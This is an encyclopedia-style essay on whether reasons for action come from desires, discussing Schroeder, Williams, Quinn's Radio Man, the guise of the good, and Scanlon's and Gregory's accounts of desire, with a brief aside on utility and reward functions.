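# Desires, Reasons and Goal-Directed Machines: Whether an Agent's Reasons Come from What It Wants

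## What is the dispute, and what do its terms mean?

In moral philosophy, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Philosophers disagree about where such reasons come from. The desire-based theory of reasons holds that they all come from what the agent wants. It is also called the Humean theory of reasons, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, though scholars doubt that he held it. Objectivists about reasons think that normative facts (facts about what counts for or against an action), rather than desires, determine what people have reason to do.

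The usual example comes from Mark Schroeder's *The Humean Theory of Reasons* (2007). Ronnie likes to dance, while Bradley can't stand even being around dancing. There will be dancing at a party tonight, and that fact is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, for whom it is a reason to stay away. The two men differ in no other way, so something in their psychologies must explain why their reasons differ. Schroeder leaves open whether the relevant state is a desire, a liking, a value or an expectation of pleasure, and he thinks that hardly anyone will dispute the case when it is put that loosely. The dispute is over whether a desire explains every reason that anyone has, in the way that something like a desire explains Ronnie's.

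In Schroeder's view, the reason is the fact about the party. Ronnie's liking for dancing helps explain why that fact is a reason for him, but he doesn't have to think about what he likes when he decides to go.

Schroeder generalises from Ronnie's case because he thinks comparing cases helps to show which features matter. Someone who wants to know what makes a shape an ellipse should compare ellipses with egg shapes, because any feature the two share, such as roundness, can be ruled out as irrelevant. Reasons that everybody has allow no such comparison, because people have too many features in common. Reasons that only some people have are more instructive, but not all of them involve likings. Al has promised to meet Rose at the diner and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital, so at noon they have reason to go to different places. Schroeder replies that Al and Andy share a further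 reason, to keep their promises, and that this shared reason explains the difference between them. He thinks it plausible that no shared reason explains Ronnie's in the same way.

An objectivist will dispute this point. Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), allowed that some reasons depend on our having certain desires, but denied that the desires provide them. Wanting something often makes it true that getting it would be pleasant or missing it would be distressing, and for Parfit those facts are the reasons. On this view, the enjoyment gives Ronnie his reason to go to the party, and it would give the same reason to anyone else who enjoyed dancing. Schroeder calls his own argument highly defeasible, which seems right, because it makes the desire-based theory worth investigating but falls well short of proving it.

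### Kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent notices it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister considering a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister's motivating reason might be that the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but that does not help justify the tax. If an honest minister introduced the tax because it will reduce child obesity, that fact would be both her normative reason and her motivating reason.

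Philosophers also distinguish objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what the agent believes. Parfit imagines falsely believing that his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, so he has a subjective reason to jump but no objective one. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has an objective reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know of it.

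The dispute over desires is about normative reasons in the objective sense. No one disputes that subjective reasons depend on the agent's psychology, since they depend on what the agent believes. Ronnie has an objective reason to go to the party, because there will be dancing, even if no one has told him about it.

The fact that explains an action can differ from the consideration on which the agent acts. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. The consideration that moves him is her supposed infidelity, but the fact that explains the killing is that he believes in it. A desire can likewise help explain an action without being the consideration on which the agent acts. The claim that people never act without a desire therefore does not imply that they think about their own desires when they act.

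### Two theories that share Hume's name

The Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and that a desire is always necessary. It is a psychological theory, whereas the desire-based theory of reasons concerns what counts in favour of an action, regardless of what motivates the agent.

The theory of motivation rests on a standard picture of desire, in which wanting something means being in a state that disposes one to bring it about. Philosophers contrast desire with belief by their "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to a story by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in the shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. A desire is like the list and a belief is like the record. Michael Smith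 (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, used this distinction to argue that a belief is the wrong sort of state to be a motive. A motive, he argued, is a state that embodies having a goal. A mismatch between the world and someone's goal is a ground for changing the world, whereas a mismatch between the world and a belief is a ground for changing the belief.

Smith later tried to replace the metaphor of direction of fit with a definition. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when it appears to the person not to be so, while a desire that it be so tends to survive that appearance and dispose the person to make it so. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offered counterexamples to both halves. Nicole is sure that God exists, and she goes on believing it even though she admits that the existence of evil makes it look otherwise. Sue supports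 the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win once they start to lose. By Smith's definition, Nicole's belief behaves like a desire and Sue's desire behaves like a belief. One could repair the definition by requiring that the person accept the contrary appearance as true, but accepting an appearance as true is having a belief, so the definition would use the notion it was meant to explain. Sobel and Copp suspect that direction of fit is only a metaphor, though they allow that a broader account of the distinction, based on the different roles of beliefs and desires in our mental lives, might still succeed. Their objections weaken any argument, like Smith's, that uses direction of fit to show that beliefs cannot move us.

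Even if the theory of motivation is true, the desire-based theory of reasons does not follow, as Smith himself explained. Suppose it is a principle of reason that anyone who believes that another person wants something, and that she could help to bring it about, ought to want to help. In a rational person, those beliefs would produce a desire to help, much as believing "p" and "if p then q" produces a belief in "q". That desire would then move her to act, as the theory of motivation requires, but she ought to have helped even before she had it. Smith did not claim that such a principle exists, only that someone who believes in one can accept all of the Humean theory of motivation.

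The opposite combination is just as consistent. Schroeder argues from Ronnie's case without assuming anything about what can move people. A philosopher might think that belief alone sometimes moves people, so that Bradley could go to the party merely because he believes he ought to, and still hold that Bradley has no normative reason to go unless going would serve something he wants.

People confuse the two theories because a well-known argument leads from one to the other. Its first premise is that nothing can be a reason for you unless it could motivate you, and its second is that nothing could motivate you without a desire. The conclusion is that you have no reason without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) traces the problem to the word "could". The first premise is plausible if "could" means only that the reason would motivate you if you were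 fully rational. But becoming fully rational might give you desires you now lack, so the second premise then looks doubtful. If "could" means instead that the reason would motivate you given the motivations you actually have, the first premise already assumes the conclusion.

### Williams and the deliberative route

Many readers find that argument in Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), which gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary. Readers disagree about whether Williams intended it. He began with a simple model, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it would satisfy one of his desires, and then refined it in several ways.

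The first repair is that a desire supplies no reason when it rests on a false belief, or when the agent is wrong about what would satisfy it. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he has one.

Williams also let deliberation start from more than desires in the ordinary sense. A person's "subjective motivational set", as he called it, includes those desires along with dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional response, loyalties and long-term projects. These motivations need not be selfish. Deliberation also includes much more than finding means to ends. A person can work out how to fit two aims into one week, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what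 would count as an entertaining evening. She can imagine an outcome vividly and find that she no longer wants it. On this view, someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from the motivations she already has. Williams called such reasons internal. An external reason would be one that a person has even though sound deliberation from her existing motivations could not lead her to act on it.

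Williams's test case was Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. Williams argued that if Owen still had a reason to enlist, he could come to believe that he had one by considering the matter correctly, and that coming to believe it would motivate him to enlist. But deliberation has to start from some existing motivation, and in this example Owen has none that would lead him to enlist. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

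The argument depends heavily on what sound deliberation includes. If reason contained a principle like the one in Smith's example, a person could arrive at a wholly new desire from beliefs alone, so Williams needs a separate argument that no such principle exists. Williams admitted that there is no fixed line between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. He counted this vagueness as a merit because he thought it is often unclear what people have reason to do.

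Lord and Plunkett (2017), in their survey of the debate, *Reasons internalism*, also describe a more sympathetic way into his position. The thought is that when we tell someone what she has reason to do, we are pointing to something she would be wrong, by her own standards, to ignore. A reason unconnected to anything she cares about would be hard to present to her in that way.

### Why the dispute matters for morality

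Katie needs help. Most people would say that this is a reason for anyone to help her, no matter what they are like. On the desire-based theory each person who has this reason must have some desire that explains it, and Schroeder, who accepts the theory, concedes that it seems fairly implausible that everyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the difficulty as a conflict among three claims:

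- If someone has a reason to do something, some desire of hers is the source of it.
- If an action is wrong for someone, she has a reason not to do it.
- Some actions are wrong for anyone, whatever she wants.

If not ordering genocide would have served none of Hitler's desires, the first claim implies that he had no reason to refrain. The second claim then implies that the order was not wrong for him, which contradicts the third.

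Philosophers drawn to the desire-based theory have each given up one of the remaining claims. John Mackie accepted that if an action is wrong for someone, that person has a reason to avoid it, and he concluded that nothing is really wrong. Gilbert Harman treated wrongness as relative, so that moral requirements bind only people who have implicitly made certain agreements. Philippa Foot, in a paper whose view she later abandoned, argued that an action can be wrong for a person who has no reason to avoid it. Williams left room for a similar view, since he thought one can call a man cruel or selfish without adding that he is irrational or overlooking a reason.

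Most objectivists reject the first claim because of the conflict. They can also appeal directly to cases. Lord and Plunkett mention that we seem to have a reason to help a person in need when we easily can, whatever our desires, and no reason to devote our lives to counting blades of grass, even if we want to. They advise caution with such verdicts, because it is easy to mistake a reason of very little weight for no reason at all.

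Some philosophers have tried to escape the conflict. Smith came to think that fully informed people who resolved the clashes among their desires would all end up wanting the same things, so that reasons could depend on idealised desires and still be the same for everyone. Richard Joyce replied that what people would end up wanting depends on what they wanted at first. Schroeder tries to show that people's actual desires could be enough. His theory, hypotheticalism, explains what it is to be a reason in terms of promoting the object of a desire. He also points out, in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), that the threat to morality does not depend on the details of how Ronnie's psychology explains his reason, because any account of Ronnie leaves the same difficulty about Katie once it is extended to all reasons.

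### Utilities and rewards

Parfit remarks that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of desires. They usually use a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences. Suppose Ronnie's utility function assigns 10 to an evening at the party, 4 to a film and 0 to staying at home. The order of the numbers means that he prefers the party to the film and the film to staying at home. The gaps between them matter when there is risk. A coin toss between the party and staying at home has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is more than 4, so these numbers describe someone who would choose the toss over going to the film for certain. The numbers would represent the same preferences if all three were doubled, so the 10 doesn't measure how much pleasure the party would give him or how good it is.

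With a machine, a designer can work in the other direction and write down the numbers first, in order to specify the machine's goal.

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning system a numerical score for what it does during training. A designer might give a parcel-sorting robot 1 point for every parcel it puts in the correct bin and take away 5 for every one it drops. A run with eight parcels sorted and one dropped scores 8 − 5 = 3, and a slower run with six sorted and none dropped scores 6. The training procedure uses these scores to adjust the robot so that it becomes more likely to behave as it did in the slower run.

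## Can a bare urge to act give someone a reason?

On the standard picture, a desire is only a disposition to bring something about. If desires of this kind give people reasons, then a mere tendency to do something should give a person a reason to do it. The American philosopher Warren Quinn thought this conclusion was plainly false.

Quinn's case comes from *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). A man, whom philosophers now call Radio Man, is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees switched off. He doesn't do it to hear anything or to achieve any further goal. Quinn allowed that the state might help cause the man to turn on a particular radio, but he thought it "does not make the act sensible". In his view, the state gives the man no reason to turn on the radio, even when he would lose nothing by doing so.

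Radio Man's behaviour isn't a reflex, because it depends on what else he believes and wants, as Smithies and Weiss point out in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*. He will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but he will stay out if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. His state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire should on the standard picture. But he has no feelings about radios. He doesn't enjoy turning them on, and leaving them off doesn't bother him.

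### Quinn's argument

Quinn was attacking a view he called subjectivism. According to subjectivists, the attitudes at the heart of moral thought are ones that cannot be true or false, such as desires and preferences. Quinn argued that if these attitudes are what subjectivists take them to be, they cannot rationalise anything. To rationalise an action, in his sense, is to give the person at least some reason for it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

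1. Suppose that a desire is only a functional state, one that moves a person to act in certain ways given what he believes.
2. Suppose also that a desire rationalises action just by being a state of this kind.
3. Radio Man is in a state of this kind, and it moves him to turn on radios.
4. So Radio Man has some reason to turn on radios.
5. But he has no reason to turn on radios.
6. So a state that merely moves someone to act cannot rationalise action.

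The conclusion about Radio Man also applies to ordinary desires. A hungry person usually has a reason to eat. If her hunger only moved her to put food in her mouth, it would no more give her that reason than Radio Man's state gives him one. So either hunger is more than a tendency to eat, or her reason comes from something else, such as the good the food will do her.

Nearly everything depends on step 5, and Quinn supports it only by describing the case and asking what we think.

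Quinn thought that an action makes sense only if the person thinks it leads to something good or away from something bad, and Radio Man has no such thought. Quinn accepted that desire can involve more than evaluation. In some cases, he said, we wouldn't speak of desire unless some appetite also prodded the person towards the thing, but the prodding does not supply the reason.

This positive proposal is less secure than the verdict about the radios. Smithies and Weiss imagine that Radio Man comes to believe, irrationally, that there is value in turning on radios. That belief does not seem to give him a reason. Evaluative beliefs also seem unnecessary for having a reason. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, even if it cannot form beliefs about value. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although Huck believes that morality requires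 him to turn Jim in. An objectivist can accept all of this by saying that the reason comes from what is actually good about the action, and that the thought of its goodness only helps the person act on that reason. But the objections count against anyone who thinks the reason comes from the thought itself.

### Anscombe's saucer of mud

Quinn's proposal belongs to an old tradition. The medieval scholastics had a maxim that we desire everything we desire under the aspect of the good. Orsi (2015), in *The Guise of the Good*, states the modern version, that a person sees everything she desires as good to some extent. Applied to action, the thesis is that someone who acts for a reason sees what she is doing as good.

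Elizabeth Anscombe defended a version of it in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but cannot say what is desirable about having one. She thought that if he says he "merely" wants it, without describing it further, he deprives the word "want" of its sense. If he insists on having the mud, she wrote, "we want to know what the having amounts to". He could answer that he likes the smell, because pleasure is a familiar sort of good. As Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her, the good he has in mind must "really be one of the many forms of good", but he may be mistaken in thinking that the mud has it.

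Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, argues that wanting a saucer of mud sounds like nonsense only because we don't know what the person wants to do with it. When a man in a restaurant says he wants a fish, we know he wants to eat one, and when he says it on a riverbank with a rod in his hand, we know he wants to catch one, because we know what people are usually after. Nobody knows what people usually do with saucers of mud. But if the man says he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, which is why we can conclude that he is weird. For Lenman, a want can be intelligible, in that we can tell what it is, even if it is baffling, in that we can't see why anybody would have it.

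Lenman seems right about this, and his point defeats the claim that a desire for something with no apparent good in it is strictly nonsense. But it does much less damage to Quinn's argument. We know what Radio Man will do when he sees a silent radio, and the puzzle is what he has to gain by it. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, draws a similar distinction. Anscombe asked whether it makes sense at all to describe someone as wanting something, whereas the idea Boswell takes mainly from Quinn is that an action has to make sense to the person who does it.

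### Does Radio Man want to turn on radios?

Quinn said he was not at all sure whether Radio Man's state was a desire. If it isn't, defenders of the desire-based theory can agree that Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios and still hold that desires give reasons.

Smithies and Weiss argue that Radio Man doesn't want to turn on radios. They first try to support Quinn's verdict that his disposition gives him no reason to do so. They claim that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on the basis of reflection, that she has one. Radio Man could reflect indefinitely without finding anything to be said for turning on radios. He would have to watch his own behaviour even to learn that he has the disposition, and the fact that he keeps turning on radios would be no ground for thinking it worth doing.

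Smithies and Weiss think Radio Man lacks affective experience, which presents its object in a positive or negative light, as attraction, fear and disgust do. If he felt attracted to turning on radios for its own sake, he could notice the feeling and conclude that he had some reason to do it. He wouldn't need to feel it all the time to have the reason. Someone who hates tomatoes has a reason to leave them off her plate even while she is deep in conversation, because she would feel revulsion if she thought about eating them. Smithies and Weiss then argue that, according to our ordinary concept of desire, a basic desire (one not based on any further reason) gives a person a reason to act. Since Radio Man's state gives him no reason, they conclude that it isn't a desire.

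Smithies and Weiss also think that someone can have the feeling without the motivation. David Lewis described a madman who feels pain as we do but has no motivation to get rid of it. Smithies and Weiss hold that this man still has good reason to avoid pain, because it feels awful to him and he loathes the prospect of it. On their view, he wants to avoid it even though he has no motivation to do so.

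Their argument for the verdict is limited because it concerns subjective reasons, whereas the dispute about desires is over objective ones, which reflection may fail to reveal. The test of reflection therefore cannot show that Radio Man has no objective reason to turn on radios. They also say that the disposition would not count in favour of anything, even once he knew about it, and this does apply to objective reasons. But it is very close to step 5 of Quinn's argument, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that step.

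Adding a feeling to the urge may not be enough to give someone a reason. Donald Davidson mentioned a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. Jonathan Dancy, an objectivist, thinks that if an action is silly, wanting to do it makes it no less silly. He would presumably say the same about a Radio Man who felt attracted to a dial when he saw it. Smithies and Weiss reply that the yen does give Davidson's man a reason to drink the paint, but that the prospect of being sick heavily outweighs it.

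Michael Smith suggests instead that Radio Man wouldn't like the result. Most people who are disposed to make the world a certain way also like it when it is that way, but Radio Man gets nothing out of a radio being on. Liking a result is different from feeling drawn to it beforehand. A person can long for retirement and then find it boring, or dread a cocktail party and then enjoy it. Smithies and Weiss think the attraction gives the reason, since a person can tell by reflection what attracts her but not what she would enjoy. An objectivist can accommodate Smith's suggestion more easily. If Radio Man did enjoy turning on radios, Parfit would say the enjoyment was his reason.

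### A weak reason, or an isolated desire

Someone who wants to keep the simple view of desire can deny step 5 and insist that Radio Man has a reason, though a very weak one. Schroeder, for instance, shares Lord and Plunkett's caution about judging that someone has no reason at all. Smithies and Weiss show the same caution about the paint. They think it is false that the man has no reason to drink it, but that saying he has none conveys the truth that he has no reason strong enough to act on. A critic can ask why they don't say the same about the radios.

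Quinn anticipated part of this reply by considering a case in which turning on radios has no drawbacks. If nothing counts against an action, even the slightest reason should be enough to make it sensible. Yet it still seems pointless for Radio Man to reach for the dial. This counts somewhat against the weak-reason reply, but not decisively, because our sense of what is pointless may be no more reliable than our sense of what we have no reason to do.

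Lenman gives a different answer, in defense of subjectivism. He grants that we can't make sense of reasons by examining one desire in isolation, but he thinks the radio case is a problem only for crude theories that try to. Human beings have many desires in stable, structured patterns, whereas a creature whose only desire was to keep eating plankton would probably never form the concept of a reason. Lenman describes a man who wants the radio on because he expects the music to give him pleasure. This man also wants to do things that will lead to later pleasure, knows that he might come to regret a joyless life, and knows that people tend not to like those who never have any fun. As we add such details, it becomes harder to say that some crucial element of evaluation is missing, even though we have mentioned only the man's desires and beliefs.

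This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Quinn refuted every view on which reasons come from desires, but it leaves some doubt about whether the structure of someone's desires is what gives him a reason. Lenman's listener expects pleasure and fears regret, so he differs from Radio Man in what he feels as well as in how many desires he has. A fairer test would give Radio Man many more dispositions, such as to buy batteries, repair broken radios and resist any treatment that would cure him, without making him like or care about any of it. His motivation would then be stable and well organised, but turning on radios would look no more sensible than before.

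### Dave and the car

Radio Man has no thought that turning on radios is a good idea, but Boswell discusses a real person, Dave, who did think his act was a good idea. Dave told his story on the radio programme *This American Life*. He was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it struck him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. "It seemed to make perfect sense to me," he said, and he knelt. He had never considered suicide before, and he didn't remember being sad. The driver stopped in time, got out and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave said he didn't know, and some 25 years later he still couldn't explain it.

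Boswell uses the case to introduce what philosophers call the intelligibility constraint, which says that if someone acts for a reason, the action must be intelligible to her, meaning that she must see some point in it. The constraint concerns reasons she could give if asked why she did it. Suppose Dave later discovered in therapy that he had knelt out of a buried wish for his father's forgiveness. That wish would explain what he did, but because he was unaware of it at the time, kneeling would still have been unintelligible to him.

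Defenders of the guise of the good try to explain the constraint by saying that an action is intelligible to someone because she sees something good in it. Kieran Setiya objects that seeing an action as good does not make it intelligible. His example develops a remark by Joseph Raz, who wrote that he could not choose to have coffee for the reason that he loves Sophocles. We are baffled to hear that a woman is drinking coffee because she loves Sophocles, and it doesn't help to learn that she thinks this is a reason to drink it. Dave's case supports the objection. He thought he should kneel, which is about as favourable a view of an action as anyone can take, and kneeling still made no sense to him.

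Boswell answers that the person must see a particular kind of good in the action. If the woman thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, we can understand what she is trying to do, even if we wonder how she came to think so. But Dave thought only that he should kneel, and could not have said whether kneeling would be brave, kind or useful. If he had believed that it would save five children tied to the road further on, we could have understood why he knelt.

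Boswell also explains why thinking of an action simply as good, or as what one ought to do, is not enough. According to the guise of the good, every action done for a reason aims at being good, much as every belief aims at being true. Someone who is asked why she believes it will rain cannot answer that it is true; she has to mention something like the dark clouds. In the same way, "because it's good" only repeats that the action meets its aim, and someone giving a reason has to explain how it does so.

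Some will object that having a specific good in mind isn't enough to make an action intelligible to the agent. A miser might agree that giving his employees bonuses would be charitable, yet be left so cold by the idea that he could see no point in doing it. Boswell replies that seeing the good requires really feeling or recognising the action's value, not just agreeing in the abstract that it is charitable. This is plausible, but it concedes something to the desire-based theory. The miser already has the right belief, so if what he lacks is a feeling or a concern for his employees, a defender of that theory can say that he lacks a desire.

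Boswell would disagree with Smithies and Weiss about a Radio Man who had feelings. Suppose he begins to feel attracted to turning on radios, but nothing about it strikes him as cheerful, soothing or good in any other specific way. Smithies and Weiss would say he now has a reason to turn them on. Boswell would say that Radio Man's action is still unintelligible to Radio Man himself, because a positive attitude makes an action intelligible only if what the person has in mind includes some specific good.

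### What the example establishes

Quinn's case shows that three claims cannot all be true:

- A desire is nothing more than a disposition to bring something about.
- Every desire gives the person who has it some reason to act.
- Radio Man has no reason to turn on radios.

Anyone who accepts the third claim must either hold, as Smithies and Weiss do, that a desire is more than a disposition to act, or admit that some desires give no reasons. The case is therefore a serious problem for those who hold the first two claims together, and their best reply is to insist that the urge gives a weak reason.

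The desire-based theory of reasons, however, says only that every reason has a desire that explains it, so a desire that gives no reason isn't a counterexample. To refute the theory directly, Quinn would need a reason that no desire explains, and Radio Man doesn't supply one. But the case does make the theory harder to defend. If merely being moved towards something gives no reason, anyone who says that Ronnie's desire to dance explains his reason has to say what else about the desire allows it to do so.

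Radio Man is not a counterexample to the Humean theory of motivation, because that theory concerns what moves people, and his urge does move him. The intelligibility constraint doesn't settle the dispute either, because it concerns acting for a reason rather than having one. For example, a woman asleep in a burning house has a reason to get out, even though she sees no point in doing anything while she sleeps.

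The case also leaves open what is missing. If it is a feeling, or a liking for the result, the desire-based theory can include it fairly easily. The theory faces a harder problem if T. M. Scanlon is right. He thinks the urge to turn on radios is bizarre because the man sees nothing good in their being on, and that desires in the ordinary sense already involve seeming to see a reason.

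## Is wanting something partly a matter of seeing a reason for it?

Scanlon once thought that the idea of a desire was clearer than the idea of a reason. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he wrote that this assumption had "got things almost exactly backward", because we have to understand what it is to take something to be a reason before we can understand what a desire is. He had also seen no problem with the idea that anyone who wants something has a reason to do what will get it, but by 1998 he thought that people almost never have a reason to do something because it would satisfy a desire.

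Many philosophers agree that desires don't give reasons. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, point out that Scanlon's view of desire itself is much more unusual, because he explains a psychological state in terms of a normative notion, that of a reason. He takes this notion as primitive, though he adds in his *Précis of What We Owe to Each Other* (2003) that none of his later claims depend on its being impossible to explain.

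### Judgement-sensitive attitudes

Scanlon begins with what he calls judgement-sensitive attitudes. An ideally rational person would form such an attitude whenever she judged that there was sufficient reason for it, and would lose it if she judged that the right kind of reasons did not support it. Belief and intention are the main examples. A rational woman who believes that her train leaves at six will stop believing it if she finds that she misread the timetable. A headache is different, because no one gets rid of one by judging that there is no reason to have it.

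These attitudes don't have to begin with a conscious judgement. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who doesn't doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but never thinks of them spontaneously when he makes plans with other people. He has to remind himself to go back and consider them, and his wife could reasonably wish he didn't need the reminder. We show what we take to be a reason partly through what we notice without trying.

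Something can also seem to be a reason when we judge that it isn't one. When Scanlon is annoyed with a colleague, the fact that an incident makes the colleague look bad can seem to him to be a reason to mention it at a department meeting. On reflection he may decide that it isn't a reason, yet it may still seem like one. He calls the appearance of a reason a "seeming" and the judgment about it an "assessing". On his account, a desire involves a seeming but doesn't require the person to endorse it.

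### Directed attention

A person has a desire in what Scanlon calls the directed-attention sense if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. Scanlon thinks this is roughly what we ordinarily mean by "desire".

In Scanlon's own example, he looks eagerly through the computer advertisements in the *New York Times* every Tuesday. He keeps thinking about the new models, and their features strike him as reasons to have one. His wanting a new computer consists in being in this state, and he can be in it even if he judges, on reflection, that he has no reason to buy one.

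Suppose he gives in and buys the computer. On the standard picture, his thoughts about its features told him what the machine was like, and a separate state, the desire, moved him to buy it. Scanlon says that in cases like this, the only source of motivation he can find is his taking certain considerations to be reasons. The desire moves him because it includes the thought that they are reasons. Similarly, he says a thirsty person is moved to drink because she takes the pleasure of drinking to be a reason to do so. Smith explains in *Scanlon on Desire and the Explanation of Action* that this view conflicts with the standard picture of how desires explain actions.

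Scanlon thinks that whether he actually has a reason to buy the computer depends on whether he would benefit from it. If he would, the benefits are the reason. If he wouldn't, his desire gives him at most the indirect reason that buying the computer would stop him thinking about it. His account of desire helps to support this conclusion, because it holds that every desire involves some consideration that seems to be a reason. If the consideration is a reason, then it is the reason, rather than the desire. If it isn't, the desire hasn't revealed a reason. The consideration can't always be another desire, because that desire would involve a further consideration, and the series has to end somewhere.

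This argument is less damaging to the desire-based theory than it looks. Mark Schroeder agrees that Ronnie's reason is the dancing and not his desire. Copp and Sobel think that someone could perhaps accept Scanlon's account of desire and still hold that all reasons come from desires, although anyone who did so would have to answer a charge of circularity.

Copp and Sobel also doubt that Scanlon can do without desires as a source of reasons. He holds that wanting coffee ice cream is usually evidence that one would enjoy it, and that the enjoyment is the reason to have some. But if enjoyment is only a special kind of tingle, it is hard to see why it gives us a reason when the tingle of pins and needles doesn't. If it is a tingle that we favour, then an attitude very like desire is part of the explanation. Scanlon might say that someone who enjoys an experience sees a reason for it to continue,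 but a small child can enjoy ice cream without having the concept of a reason. This seems a serious objection to anyone who says that enjoyment gives us reasons independently of our attitudes.

### A normative psychology or an ordinary one

Copp and Sobel accept that a judgement about reasons can move a rational person without any further motive, but they think this concedes very little. If a woman explains that she phoned a friend because she expected to enjoy the conversation, it would be odd for her to add that she is rational, yet her being rational is part of why her judgement led to the call. Likewise, a man who breaks off a conversation with his wife to stop their child falling downstairs wouldn't mention that he loves the child, though his love is part of the explanation. A defender of the Humean theory of motivation can say that being rational includes wanting to do what one thinks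 one has reason to do, or at least having a disposition that works as a desire does. The dispute is then close to verbal. Even if judgements about reasons can move us by themselves, it doesn't follow that every motive includes such a judgement.

Copp and Sobel's most important objection concerns the word "should". Scanlon says that a judgement-sensitive attitude is partly defined by the fact that it should respond to certain judgements. They think he could mean either of two things, and that both raise problems.

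Scanlon might mean that beliefs, intentions and desires partly consist in requirements of reason. To say that someone wants a computer would then be partly to say how she ought to respond to reasons. Since Scanlon denies that facts about reasons are facts about the natural world, our everyday explanations of people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires would not be purely empirical. Copp and Sobel find this conclusion so radical that they doubt he intended it.

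Alternatively, Scanlon might mean that a desire is a complicated set of dispositions which, in a rational person, responds to judgements about reasons. This would be a form of functionalism, the widely held theory that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. But Scanlon had objected that a "purely functional state", such as Radio Man's, leaves out something essential to most desires. If functionalism is true, desires in his own directed-attention sense are also functional states, and so is taking something to be a reason.

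The second option is the better one for Scanlon, and it doesn't defeat his view. He can say that Radio Man is in the wrong kind of functional state, one that includes no tendency to see anything as a reason. But Radio Man may also lack other dispositions. Copp and Sobel suggest that someone who desires coffee ice cream is disposed to look for it, plan how to get some, notice when a shop sells it and think about it. She might also stop wanting it if she thought there was good reason not to have it. A defender of the Humean theory can accept all of this, so Scanlon needs some other argument that what Radio Man lacks is the appearance of a reason.

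The appearance of a reason may not be enough to produce a desire. Copp and Sobel imagine that the man who reads the computer advertisements says he has a compulsive preoccupation. The features keep striking him as reasons to buy a computer, but he insists that he has no desire for one and wishes the thoughts would stop. If this is possible, directed attention is at most one of several dispositions that make up a desire. Scanlon also left open whether taking something to be a reason is a kind of belief or a special attitude that cannot be true or false. If it is such an attitude, defenders of the Humean theory would have little cause to object to his account of desire.

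### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In *Might Desires Be Beliefs about Normative Reasons for Action?*, Alex Gregory (2017) defends the simpler and bolder view that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. On this view, if you have lost your scarf and believe that this gives you a reason to buy another today, you want to buy one.

The view that wanting something is believing there are reasons for it explains why evidence affects what we want. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you think about the sights, the food and the weather. You answer a question about your own mind by considering the reasons for going, which makes sense if your desire is a belief about those reasons. The view would also explain how a moral judgement can be a belief and still motivate us, even if only desires can motivate.

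Gregory argues that desires can be beliefs even though the two have opposite directions of fit, because a single state can have both directions provided they concern different things. If you believe you have a reason to buy a scarf, your belief ought to fit the facts about your reasons, and it also disposes you to buy one.

Gregory thinks that if desires are beliefs about reasons, we can settle the dispute about whether what we ought to do depends on our desires. What it is rational for us to do would depend on them, because it depends on what we believe, but what we have reason to do would not, because our beliefs can be false. Defenders of the desire-based theory can hardly accept that our reasons don't depend on our desires, so they have to reject Gregory's account of desire.

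### Desires as perceptions of value

Other philosophers, including Graham Oddie, think that desires are more like perceptions than like beliefs. A straight stick half under water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, they think, a thing we desire appears good to us whether or not we believe it is good. Gregory counts Scanlon's account as a theory of this kind, though Scanlon writes of apparent reasons rather than apparent goodness.

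One argument for comparing desires to perceptual appearances is that both can conflict without making us irrational. Someone who resolves to eat less cake may want both to accept a slice at a party and to refuse it. This is no more irrational than a stick's looking bent and feeling straight, whereas believing both that it is bent and that it is straight would be irrational. But Gregory's theory can also accommodate conflicting desires, since you can believe without contradiction that you have a reason to eat the cake, because it tastes good, and also a reason not to.

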